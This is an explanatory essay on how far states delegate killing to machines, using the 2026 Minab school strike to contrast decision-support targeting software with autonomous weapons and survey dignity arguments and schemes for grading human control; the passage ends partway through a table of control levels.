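# Dehumanisation of War: How Much Killing States May Delegate to Machines

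## What it means to delegate killing to a machine

Armed forces delegate killing when they have machines do some of the work of choosing, approving and carrying out attacks. The machine may be a program that recommends targets to an officer, or a weapon that picks and strikes targets on its own after launch. Many governments, lawyers and philosophers call this a dehumanisation of war, and since 2014 states have discussed at the United Nations in Geneva whether and how to limit it. Much of the disagreement depends on which part of an attack the machine performs.

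### One strike, step by step

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Munitions experts identified the wreckage as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths, although officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found it responsible. People took part in nearly every step of this attack, so it is a useful case for examining what the machine contributed.

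The first step is finding a target, which here probably happened long before the war. Albergotti (2026), drawing on former military officials, reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts usually build lists of fixed targets over decades from satellite images and other intelligence. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, maintains the lists, and military lawyers examine them. The Minab compound, a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, was very likely listed this way.

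Identifying the target means establishing what it is. The school building had once belonged to the base, but satellite images show that a wall went up to separate them sometime between 2013 and 2016. One American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, nobody saw the note, because the military's systems did not exchange data. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) to the defense secretary says that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

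Somebody then has to choose which entries on the list to hit, in what order and with which weapons. Software did much of this work in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program built by Palantir, to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Accounts differ on the role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that works with Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reported that it helps identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

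Under American doctrine, people approve strikes. Reviewers normally check each planned target 24 to 48 hours beforehand, and a commander gives the order. This step failed badly at Minab, if the sources in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, are right. They said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave the reason as "expediency".

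The attack was the most mechanical part. A cruise missile flies without a pilot, but people choose its destination, and officers at Central Command had reportedly created the coordinates from the old data.

The last step is assessment, which establishes whether the weapon hit its intended target and what else it hit. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Cohen reports that within a week analysts had finished the first two phases of the standard "battle damage assessment", which pointed to American responsibility. The third phase, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it, but one of Cohen's unnamed sources said the two could have run at the same time.

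It is still disputed whether people or software were to blame, and by late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts and thought AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since a simple internet search turned up the school. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from six months later, in which officials familiar with the inquiry listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as well as outdated intelligence and a wrong classification. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), which quotes the retired general David Petraeus as believing that a person made the final decision. These accounts rest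 largely on unnamed officials, but they conflict less than they seem to, because a program that ranks targets from a faulty database will repeat its errors, and a commander in a hurry may then approve the target.

### Two kinds of machine

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the order to attack to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both can take over much of the same work, and the important difference is whether a person approves the attack.

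| Step | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Combines satellite images, radar, intercepted messages and other data | Searches an area with its own sensors |
| Identifying | Labels objects in the data, for example as tanks or aircraft | Compares sensor readings with a stored description of a target |
| Selecting | Ranks possible targets and suggests weapons | Picks something that fits the description |
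| Approving | A person approves the target | A person approves switching the weapon on, without knowing the exact target |
| Attacking | A person orders the attack and a separate weapon carries it out | The weapon strikes |
| Assessing | Can help analysts compare images from before and after | Some defensive guns check their own hits; otherwise people must look |

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, locates the core problem in the approval row. An autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user does not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The officers who approved the Minab strike knew exactly where the missile would land but were wrong about what stood there, whereas someone who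 launches an autonomous weapon may have an excellent description of the target without knowing exactly where the weapon will strike.

In practice, the line between the two kinds is unclear. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. One of their examples is "last mile targeting", in which a weapon that has lost its link to the operator completes the attack by itself. Such a weapon can begin its flight under human control and end it as an autonomous weapon. The United States also classes weapons as "semi-autonomous" if they engage only targets a human operator has selected. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, thinks the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous is already hard to find, and gives the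 example of a fighter pilot who checks that the bombs hold the right coordinates and seem to be working, then drops them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Delegation before AI

Soldiers were leaving the choice of victim to weapons long before computers existed. A mine is set off by the next person, vehicle or ship to come along, perhaps years after it was laid. Many people would hesitate to call such a crude weapon autonomous, though whether it is autonomous makes no difference to the person who steps on it. Saxon distinguishes automatic systems, which repeat a fixed routine, from autonomous ones, which vary their behaviour to reach a goal that a human has set.

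Navies delegate far more of the work to ship defence guns, but in a much narrower setting. Many use the Phalanx, a gun that shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft. The US Navy says it performs "its own search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions", which is almost the whole sequence from Minab without the approval step. The crew approves in advance by switching the gun to automatic mode, because an incoming missile may leave too little time to approve each shot. Air-defence missile batteries such as the American Patriot can also engage targets automatically while a crew watches and can stop them. By one count that Saxon cites, at least thirty countries have supervised defensive systems like these.

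The Israeli Harpy goes further. It is a loitering munition, a missile that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal and then dives onto the radar, with no human decision after launch. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that a person is always involved in acquiring targets and that current systems have no loitering mode. But the company's promotional material described a weapon that "loiters for many hours, detecting and attacking emitting targets". Outsiders cannot determine from such statements how much a weapon does without human involvement, and states face the same difficulty whenever they try to check one another.

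A weapon's sophistication is a poor guide to how much a state has delegated to it. The Harpy need only recognise a radar signal, but it searches a wide area for hours, while the Phalanx defends the ship that carries it. What the weapon may attack also matters. South Korea and Israel have placed guns along their borders that can detect approaching soldiers or infiltrators and respond with lethal force. Because these guns target people, they provoke objections that a gun firing at missiles does not.

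### Two meanings of dehumanisation

Some of those objections concern the people who kill. Fewer of them take part, and Boulanin and colleagues describe a growing distance in "time, space and understanding" between the decision to use force and its consequences. Other objections concern the people who die, whom the attacker treats as objects or as data. Dehumanisation can mean either, and arguments about autonomous weapons often shift between the two meanings.

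Removing people from an attack and reducing its targets to data can happen separately. A pilot who flies an armed drone from another continent takes part in the whole attack, but may still think of the man on the screen as a data point to clear before the shift is over. An autonomous weapon that attacks only empty vehicles removes people from the attack almost completely, yet it reduces nobody to data, because nobody is inside. At Minab, analysts, reviewers and commanders all had a hand in the strike, but the children appeared in the targeting record only as part of a naval base.

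A government that requires a human signature on every attack keeps people involved but may do nothing to change how those people see the target. One that forbids machines to attack people but lets them attack radars protects potential victims from being processed as data, while accepting that fewer soldiers will take part in fighting.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers attacks with any weapon. In 2019 states agreed in Geneva that this includes autonomous weapons and that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Three of the law's duties come up constantly.

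Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, so they may target a naval base but not the primary school next door.

Under the rule of proportionality, commanders must call off an attack, even on a lawful target, if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They may bomb an ammunition depot even though the blast will probably damage a nearby farmhouse, but they may not bring down an apartment block full of people to kill one rifleman on the roof.

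Precautions are the practical steps that make the other duties possible: verifying the target, choosing a weapon and a time that spare civilians, and warning people where circumstances allow. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence in the Minab strike showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to EconoTimes, a UN mission went further and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

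Autonomous weapons make all of these duties harder to meet because the duties require judgments about a particular place at a particular time. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that a user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in an attack and able to limit them as the law requires. Suppose that a loitering weapon finds the radar it is meant to destroy three hours after launch, and that a line of refugees has since stopped beside the radar. The commander's assessment, though sound at launch, no longer holds when the weapon attacks.

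States discuss such problems mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in force since 1983 that prohibits or restricts weapons likely to cause excessive injury or to strike indiscriminately. Its members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement.

### What a national position has to settle

A government does not have to wait for Geneva before deciding what its own forces may do. Its position needs answers to six questions.

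1. Which harm is the policy meant to prevent? Civilian deaths are one candidate. Others are attacks for which nobody answers, and the offence to human dignity that some people see in any killing by a machine.
2. Which measure of control will it require? Boulanin and colleagues distinguish limits on what the weapon may do, control over its surroundings (keeping civilians out of the area, for instance), and supervision by a person who can intervene.
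3. Which targets may a machine attack? A rule that admits missiles and radars could still exclude people.
4. In which places, and for how long? An hour over open sea is a different proposition from a day over a city.
5. What legal form should the limits take? A defence ministry can change its own directive far more easily than a statute or a treaty.
6. How will anyone check compliance? The American system had legal scrutiny, human reviewers and database warnings before Minab, and more than four months after the strike Congress was still asking for the findings.

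## Deciding which harm the policy should prevent

Governments that want to limit autonomous weapons may be trying to prevent different harms. A government concerned only with civilian deaths can accept a weapon that reliably spares civilians. If its concern is the enemy soldiers whom machines kill, better accuracy doesn't resolve the objection, because those soldiers are lawful targets. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, therefore want to base a ban on human dignity. They argue that a ban based on protecting civilians implies that machines may attack soldiers as long as civilians are unharmed, and that it is open to "technological fixes".

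Four arguments link delegated killing to dehumanisation, and each concerns a different harm. Opponents reply that machines may one day kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do, so a government that restricts them could be choosing a higher death toll.

### The dignity of the person killed

The lawyer Christof Heyns brought autonomous weapons before the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, as its Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, distinguishes whether machines can attack lawfully from whether they should hold the power of life and death even if they can. His case against giving them that power runs roughly as follows:

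1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, and enemy soldiers keep it even when the law permits killing them.
2. Respecting that worth requires somebody to consider whether this killing, in these circumstances, is necessary.
3. A machine cannot consider this, because it has no understanding of what a life is worth.
4. The person who activates an autonomous weapon cannot do so either, without knowing whom it will attack or in what situation.
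5. Killing people with such a weapon therefore violates their dignity, even if the attack is otherwise lawful.

Other philosophers reach the same conclusion for slightly different reasons. According to Saxon, Peter Asaro holds that people deserve a valid reason before they lose their lives, and that an algorithm's calculation is no substitute for human review. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn draw on Immanuel Kant's view that people have a worth beyond any price. To program a robot to kill a human, they write, "is to treat a rational being as if it were merely an object". Pop (2018), who is sceptical of the whole approach, quotes them in *Autonomous weapons systems*, an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

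The premise that somebody must consider each killing is the hardest to defend. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it. The law lets commanders attack enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters. Heyns acknowledges that commanders do not have to establish that a particular fighter poses a threat. Saxon adds that no rule entitles victims to a reason, and that civilians killed lawfully as a side effect of an attack are unlikely to know the reasoning behind it.

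Heyns supports the premise by comparing the programmer with a legislature that makes the death penalty mandatory. He thinks such a law violates the right to life because it fixes the sentence for everyone who meets certain criteria before any judge has considered the case. The comparison is imperfect, since a court has a prisoner in custody and time to hear the evidence. Heyns asks for human deliberation "somewhere in the decision-making loop", not for a decision over every shot. That standard allows artillery, but it may also allow a commander to launch an autonomous weapon after careful thought. If so, the disagreement is about how much the commander must know.

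International case law gives the argument little support because, Saxon finds, courts usually treat killing and degradation as separate wrongs. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity, and the European Court of Human Rights examines the right to life separately from the ban on degrading treatment. Germany's Constitutional Court is an exception, because it regards life as the basis of dignity. These rulings matter more to a government that wants to claim that the law already forbids killing by machine than to one that wants to change the law.

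Pop asks how death from an autonomous weapon differs from death from a missile, a drone or an air strike, and finds no satisfactory answer in the literature. In *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, Adam Saxton (2016) asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with substantially more dignity than soldiers killed by autonomous guns would. Machines could arguably even improve matters, since *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and in misery, which a weapon that killed at once would avoid.

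Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, answer that the indignity lies in how the attacker selects the target, not in what the explosion does to the body. They have a point, because a process can be wrong even when its outcome is right. A court that convicted people by tossing a coin would wrong them even if it happened to convict only the guilty. But Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, argues that a process that reliably obeys the laws of war cannot be arbitrary, because it must be responding to the facts those laws make relevant. A coin toss does not respond to the facts, so it can be right only by luck. Human selection can also fail Renic and Schwarz's test. People approved the strike on Minab, apparently without any of them considering the children.

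According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, critics need to name a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always violates dignity, and they have not agreed on one. Lim (2019) notes in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting that the weapons threaten dignity begs the question. Haiden (2025) proposes the feature named in his title, *Non-conscious on conscious violence*. Landmines have this feature too, although a critic could accept that and object to mines as well. Pop considers the idea that dignity is a high rank which all humans share, so that a lower entity violates it by killing one of them. She rejects this because bacteria and wild animals would then violate human dignity whenever they killed somebody.

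Part of the trouble is the word "dignity" itself, which Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls an "essentially open concept". That openness has helped fierce political opponents agree on texts that contain the word. Zając reports that Birnbacher considers three uses of it illegitimate: applying it to something other than an individual, such as the human species; calling every immoral act a violation of dignity; and using it to express disgust and end the conversation. Birnbacher instead ties dignity to a short list of basic rights, including the right not to suffer severe humiliation. According to Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Birnbacher accepts that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity through the intense dread they cause, but says missiles and remotely piloted drones could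 do the same.

Birnbacher leaves soldiers out because he considers them active players in war. Zając otherwise builds on his work but thinks this is a mistake. The law protects soldiers from treachery and unnecessary suffering, so an army can wrong a soldier whom it may lawfully kill.

Zając concludes that only the argument from mercy is both valid and distinct from other objections to these weapons, though he thinks it too weak to justify a global ban. Heyns explains that at present the law must permit an attack and a human being must also think it warranted, and that these weapons would remove the second barrier. In December 1943, for example, the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Saxon rejects the dignity argument but cites a Prussian officer in 1871 who had orders to shoot demonstrators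 as a last resort and preferred to strike them with the flat of his sabre.

Adam Saxton, following the philosopher Michael Walzer, thinks that compassion of this kind goes beyond what morality requires in war. If so, soldiers have no right to it, and a machine that shows none does not violate their dignity. More people may still die when machines make the decision than when soldiers do, and a government can count the additional deaths as a harm without settling what dignity means.

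A policy based on dignity would also be hard to enforce. In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker expects many weapons to have an autonomous mode that the operator can switch on or off, so outsiders would not know whether a particular death had violated anyone's dignity. Baker also considers the moral idea of dignity recent and distinctly Western. This objection is weaker, because Chengeta's *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* traces the related African idea of *ubuntu*, or humanity, back to precolonial Zimbabwe, and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly protects dignity.

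### The dignity of those who delegate

Saxon thinks the harm is to those who delegate the killing. He argues that part of a person's dignity lies in reasoning about things that matter, and few decisions matter more than whether to take a life. Soldiers and officials who hand this decision to a machine give up some of what makes them moral agents, people who make choices and answer for them. Heyns extends the point to the citizens in whose name an army fights.

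Saxon attributes most of the harm to speed. When weapons react to one another faster than people can follow, nobody can recognise bad reasoning in time to stop it. Investigators may later learn from the records which data led to a shot, but they will not find a human reason for it. Saxon expects the harm to accumulate, as people who seldom apply the law to hard cases lose the ability to do so and fewer of them understand how the law works.

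All this assumes that the machine takes over a decision. Baker and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, both cited by Renic and Schwarz, argue that a weapon only executes targeting rules that people have written, so people still decide. Thompson Chengeta answers that if a machine makes all the critical decisions without human control, people have delegated the responsibility to judge. Which description fits depends on how much is still undecided when someone activates the weapon. An officer who switches on a ship's gun as a missile approaches has already made nearly all the decisions, but very few have been made when an officer releases a weapon over a city for a day.

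Saxon also argues that people's trust in autopilots does not justify trusting autonomous weapons. An autopilot follows mechanical rules such as altitude limits, whereas a weapon would have to apply vague and sometimes contradictory principles. He admits it may be arrogant to deny soldiers a weapon that would expose them to less danger. He also accepts that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers terrible memories, and that more people may die if human soldiers keep making decisions about killing. He answers that dignity must sometimes outweigh even the right to life.

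A government that adopts this argument has to defend the extra deaths. Officers may volunteer to bear the burden of judgment, but some of the people killed could be conscripts and civilians who had no say. The prediction that judgment will decline is also uncertain. Saxon supports it mainly with philosophy and legal theory, and offers very little evidence about soldiers who have worked with automated weapons.

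However, his argument covers more than autonomous weapons. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions (automation bias), and an officer who approves a program's recommendations without thinking gives up the same decision, despite signing off on it.

### Killing as a system

Renic and Schwarz start from the fact that many of the worst killings in history were calm and orderly. The organisers sorted people into categories, spread responsibility so thinly that few felt it, and made the work routine. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons have the same features, since software classifies the targets and responsibility is divided among programmers, commanders and operators. They conclude that these weapons are likely to weaken the restraints on killing, as the earlier systems did.

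The examples differ greatly in scale and purpose. During the Second Boer War, British forces pursued guerrillas in drives "organised like a sporting shoot" and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. The SS sewed a coloured triangle on each camp prisoner's uniform to show the prisoner's category, such as political prisoner or Jehovah's Witness. In Vietnam, the American military under Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, judged progress by the body count. Its soldiers came to see anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy.

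Renic and Schwarz regard systematic violence as a spectrum that starts with the routine and unproblematic, and the laws of war are themselves a system of fixed rules. They worry about "intensified systematization", in which calculation, classification and optimisation take over, but they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide. They do not say where on the spectrum intensified systematization begins, so a government would have to set the threshold itself.

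Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain why people cooperate in such systems. In 1973, Kelman described three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation allows people to leave moral decisions to a superior. Routinisation breaks the work into steps that give them little occasion to ask moral questions. Dehumanisation puts the victims outside the group to whom moral rules apply. Kelman thought that perpetrators were dehumanised too, because they no longer acted on their own values. Renic and Schwarz believe that a computer can have the same authority as a superior, because operators rarely understand its calculations and have little choice but to trust it.

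The psychologist Albert Bandura later used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways in which people switch off their own standards, such as using euphemisms, shifting responsibility and ignoring the consequences. Nick Haslam, also a psychologist, distinguished likening people to animals from likening them to machines or objects. Renic and Schwarz find some of both in the American drone programme. People there sometimes likened targets to pests, and one intelligence source said that to an analyst a target was "just a 'selector'", jargon for an identifier such as a phone number.

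It is less clear that distance or automation causes dehumanisation. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, 65 per cent of participants gave a man in another room what they believed was the strongest electric shock. Only 30 per cent gave it when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate. Bandura and two colleagues found in 1975 that people gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for them, or had overheard somebody describe the victims as animals. Distance and contempt both made it easier to hurt someone, but neither experiment shows that distance produces contempt, and neither involved an automated weapon.

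Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly among policymakers, while many accounts of the strikes themselves describe intimacy with the targets and psychological strain on the crews. A camera can make a distant person seem very close, but nobody needs to watch the camera on an autonomous weapon, so its effect might be worse than a drone's. Adam Saxton, who defends such weapons against the dignity argument, thinks the real danger is that soldiers who feel further removed from the killing may feel less responsible for it.

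Another weakness of the historical comparison is that leaders had chosen the policy before any system carried it out. The American military chose to measure progress in Vietnam by counting bodies, and another army could use autonomous weapons under orders that reward restraint. The machines would still replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Zając, who defends the weapons, agrees that complete obedience is a valid concern, because soldiers' reluctance is a barrier to unjust wars.

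This risk grows with the number of attacks and the pressure to produce results. It also arises when people approve targets that software recommends, as they did in Iran.

### People as data

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) uses "digital dehumanisation" to mean reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. An autonomous weapon's sensors measure properties such as weight, heat and movement, and its software checks whether the measurements match a target profile, the stored description of a target. The campaign argues that the weapon treats people as objects because these measurements cannot represent their humanity.

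Image recognition works in a similar way. Renic and Schwarz explain that the software receives a picture as numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel, and returns a label with a degree of confidence. The label is based on patterns learned from labelled examples, so it is always an approximation. A person whose appearance or behaviour happens to fit the pattern cannot know this or object.

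Reducing people to data cannot fully explain what is wrong with autonomous weapons. The campaign says that doing so is not always problematic, and mentions school grades and mortgage decisions as milder cases. Human soldiers use crude categories too. A sniper looks for a uniform, and the law allows this. But the sniper may notice that the person wearing it is wounded or trying to surrender, while the weapon responds only to what its profile and sensors cover. If better profiles would remove the objection, it is an objection to errors, and otherwise it is the argument about the victim's dignity again, with the same difficulties.

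Even so, the idea is useful to a government because officials can inspect a target profile. They can ask who wrote it, what data it came from and whether the user can know what will match it. They can also prohibit profiles that describe people.

### The humanitarian case for machines

Sharkey supports a ban but advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. She sorts the objections to autonomous weapons into three classes. The first concerns what the machines can do, particularly whether they can obey the laws of war. The second concerns the need for human judgment, which includes dignity. The third concerns consequences, such as governments starting wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. She finds the first class most convincing. No one has written a definition of a civilian that a computer can apply, and a machine may not recognize that insurgents are burying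 their dead or that somebody has forced a child to carry a rifle.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots can lack the emotions that "cloud their judgment", and so could do better than soldiers. Heyns, who opposes fully autonomous weapons, explains the reasoning fairly. A frightened soldier who meets an unknown person may shoot at once to survive. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can move closer and fire only if the person fires first. It does not tire or take revenge, and its sensors may collect information that a soldier would miss. If this happened often enough, robots would save many lives. Heyns adds that commanders may have a duty to use technology that improves their targeting.

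There is ample evidence that people behave badly in war. Saxon quotes a British soldier's memory of the first day of the Somme in 1916, when some Germans were climbing out of their trenches with their hands up: "To us they had to be killed." He also cites a historian's account of soldiers in the Second World War and Vietnam who were bitter about their own losses and took revenge at the first opportunity. Soldiers also harm civilians by mistake. Renic and Schwarz cite a study by Larry Lewis that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan to human misidentification. In 2011 Jacob Kellenberger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that a robot could be programmed to behave more ethically and far more cautiously than a human being.

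Human failure does not prove that machines would succeed, though. For Arkin's prediction to hold, several other things would have to be true:

- The machine must distinguish civilians from fighters at least as well as soldiers do in the same place. Heyns finds this plausible against a declared enemy force in an area with few civilians. Most present-day wars involve irregular fighters, often in cities, whom soldiers can identify only by interpreting their behaviour.
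- Armies must choose caution. A robot can wait for the other side to shoot first only if its owners are willing to lose robots. Heyns fears that manufacturers will instead design weapons to use all the force that the law allows.
- The number of attacks must not rise too much. If machines halve the civilian deaths in each attack but the army attacks three times as often, the total goes up by half.
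- Mistakes must not repeat themselves. One soldier's panic affects one encounter, whereas a fault in a target profile affects every weapon that uses it.
- The atrocities in question must come from fear and anger. Otto Ohlendorf, who oversaw the execution of about 90,000 Jews, boasted that he had allowed "no atrocities or brutalities". A commander like that would find an obedient machine very convenient.
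- The machine must do better than a soldier who has the same sensors. Sharkey points out that information from such technology could go to human commanders, who would keep the decision.

Arkin's case for autonomous weapons is considerably weaker when they are compared with well-equipped soldiers. Much of the benefit he hopes for could come from better information, and some of it from remotely controlled machines, whose operators are also out of danger. Autonomy itself adds most where communication fails or people cannot react quickly enough. Misidentification can also result from outdated records rather than poor sensors, as the Minab strike shows.

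A weapon could still meet the conditions in some settings, so a government that cares mainly about civilians would have to say how well it must perform. Heyns does not ask for perfection and suggests a blind comparison, in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell whether people or machines selected the targets. But he thinks matching the average soldier is too low a standard, partly because peers usually judge soldiers accused of wrongdoing and sympathise with them. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights requires that new weapons strengthen the protection of the right to life. A standard that only counted violations would miss a problem Zając raises: a machine might commit fewer violations than soldiers overall and yet sometimes do what hardly any soldier would, such as deliberately shooting a toddler.

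### From argument to policy

A government can accept several of these arguments, but the policies they support will sometimes conflict. A performance standard would allow a highly accurate weapon that attacks soldiers, but a policy based on the target's dignity would forbid it. Requiring people to deliberate over each attack could exclude a machine that had proved safer than people. Officials therefore need to say which harm takes priority when they cannot prevent all of them.

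Civilian deaths are the least controversial harm to prevent, because people on every side of the dignity debate want to avoid them. But a policy aimed only at preventing them does little to protect the soldiers whom machines would kill, and it relies on tests that may not resemble the next war. A government that wants to protect soldiers as well, or doubts the tests, has reason to add one of the stricter limits.

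| Harm to prevent | Policy it implies | What the policy would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of the target's dignity | A ban on attacking people with autonomous weapons, however accurate | Autonomous attacks on missiles, radars and empty vehicles |
| Loss of moral agency by those who delegate | Human deliberation over each attack, with enough time and information to refuse | Attacks that people have considered, even if a machine would make fewer errors |
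| Systematic killing | Limits on the number and pace of attacks, including those that software recommends, and no body counts as a measure of success | Autonomous weapons on a small scale |
| Reduction of people to data | A ban on target profiles that describe people, and inspection of all others | Profiles of military equipment |
| Civilian deaths | A performance standard that compares machines with well-equipped soldiers in the same setting and counts total deaths | Autonomous attacks on soldiers, if the weapon meets the standard |

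## Grading the degree of human involvement

A government that wants people to keep control over killing must decide how much control is enough. Since 2013 the British organisation Article 36 has campaigned for "meaningful human control" over each attack. The phrase caught on with many states, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, think its "constructive ambiguity" helped by letting governments with opposing positions discuss it. But the phrase is too ambiguous to help an official decide whether the army may buy a particular weapon.

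Researchers and armed forces have tried to make the idea more exact with labels, ranked levels, conditional rules, checklists and, in October 2026, a numerical score.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common scheme has three grades. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack without that person's approval, and on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody takes part after activation.

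Being in the loop can mean very little. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, retells an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Other people have already chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians and picked the bombs. The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. The onboard computer suggests when to release them, and they fall only if the pilot agrees. They then steer themselves by GPS. The pilot cannot see the compound or tell whether a bus has just parked there. The term "in the loop" describes this pilot as well as an officer who studies live video for an hour before ordering a strike.

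The boundary between on and out of the loop is no clearer. According to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), the two differ only in degree. The entry classes a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a certain area as out of the loop because the gun selects and attacks targets by itself, even though the commander who switched it on can also switch it off. It classes the Phalanx ship gun and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, the same way because people react far too slowly to supervise them properly. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat both as supervised weapons, which would put their crews on the loop.

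"Semi-autonomous" is similarly ambiguous. *Warfare* uses it as another name for on-the-loop weapons, whereas in American usage an operator must have selected the target. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon's 2023 directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if an operator merely supervises it. An official who hears that a weapon is semi-autonomous therefore doesn't know whether a person chose the target or just had a chance to stop the attack.

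The labels also lack the legal force that some people attribute to them. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a nonexistent American requirement for a human in the loop. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not specify a degree of control.

A single label for a whole weapon also hides which tasks the machine performs. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, lists several tasks that weapons have taken over, including pointing out possible targets to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in on the target at the end. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) propose stating the degree of autonomy separately for each function, and suggest using the steps that American officers call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They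 are much less troubled by a machine that tracks a target a person has identified than by one that finds a target for a person to track. They would also state whether a weapon was designed to attack people or objects.

This is an improvement, although it gives up the simple ranking that made the loop terms attractive. If one weapon finds and tracks targets by itself and another only engages them by itself, neither is clearly more autonomous. Officials would have to decide which functions matter most.

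### Noel Sharkey's five levels

Engineers have long used finer scales, often with ten steps from manual operation to full autonomy. Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* adapts this research into five levels for weapons. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on these weapons. He is a different person from Amanda Sharkey, who advises campaigners against relying on dignity alone.

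He grades the levels by the kind of thinking they allow. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic reasoning from slow deliberation. Automatic reasoning is fine for riding a bicycle but dangerous for choosing targets, because people using it suppress doubt, imagine intentions, accept suggestions and overlook missing information. They may mistake rakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or think a man is hostile because they see him firing a gun but not the wolf hunting his goats.

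| Level | Noel Sharkey's wording | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack" | Ideal | The commander knows the situation, has time to think and can call the attack off |
| 2 | "program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack" | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | People in a hurry tend to take the target at the top of a ranked list |
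| 3 | "program selects target and a human must approve before attack" | Unacceptable | People come to trust the program and stop looking for contrary evidence |
| 4 | "program selects target and a human has restricted time to veto" | Unacceptable | The attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, and there is no time for doubt |
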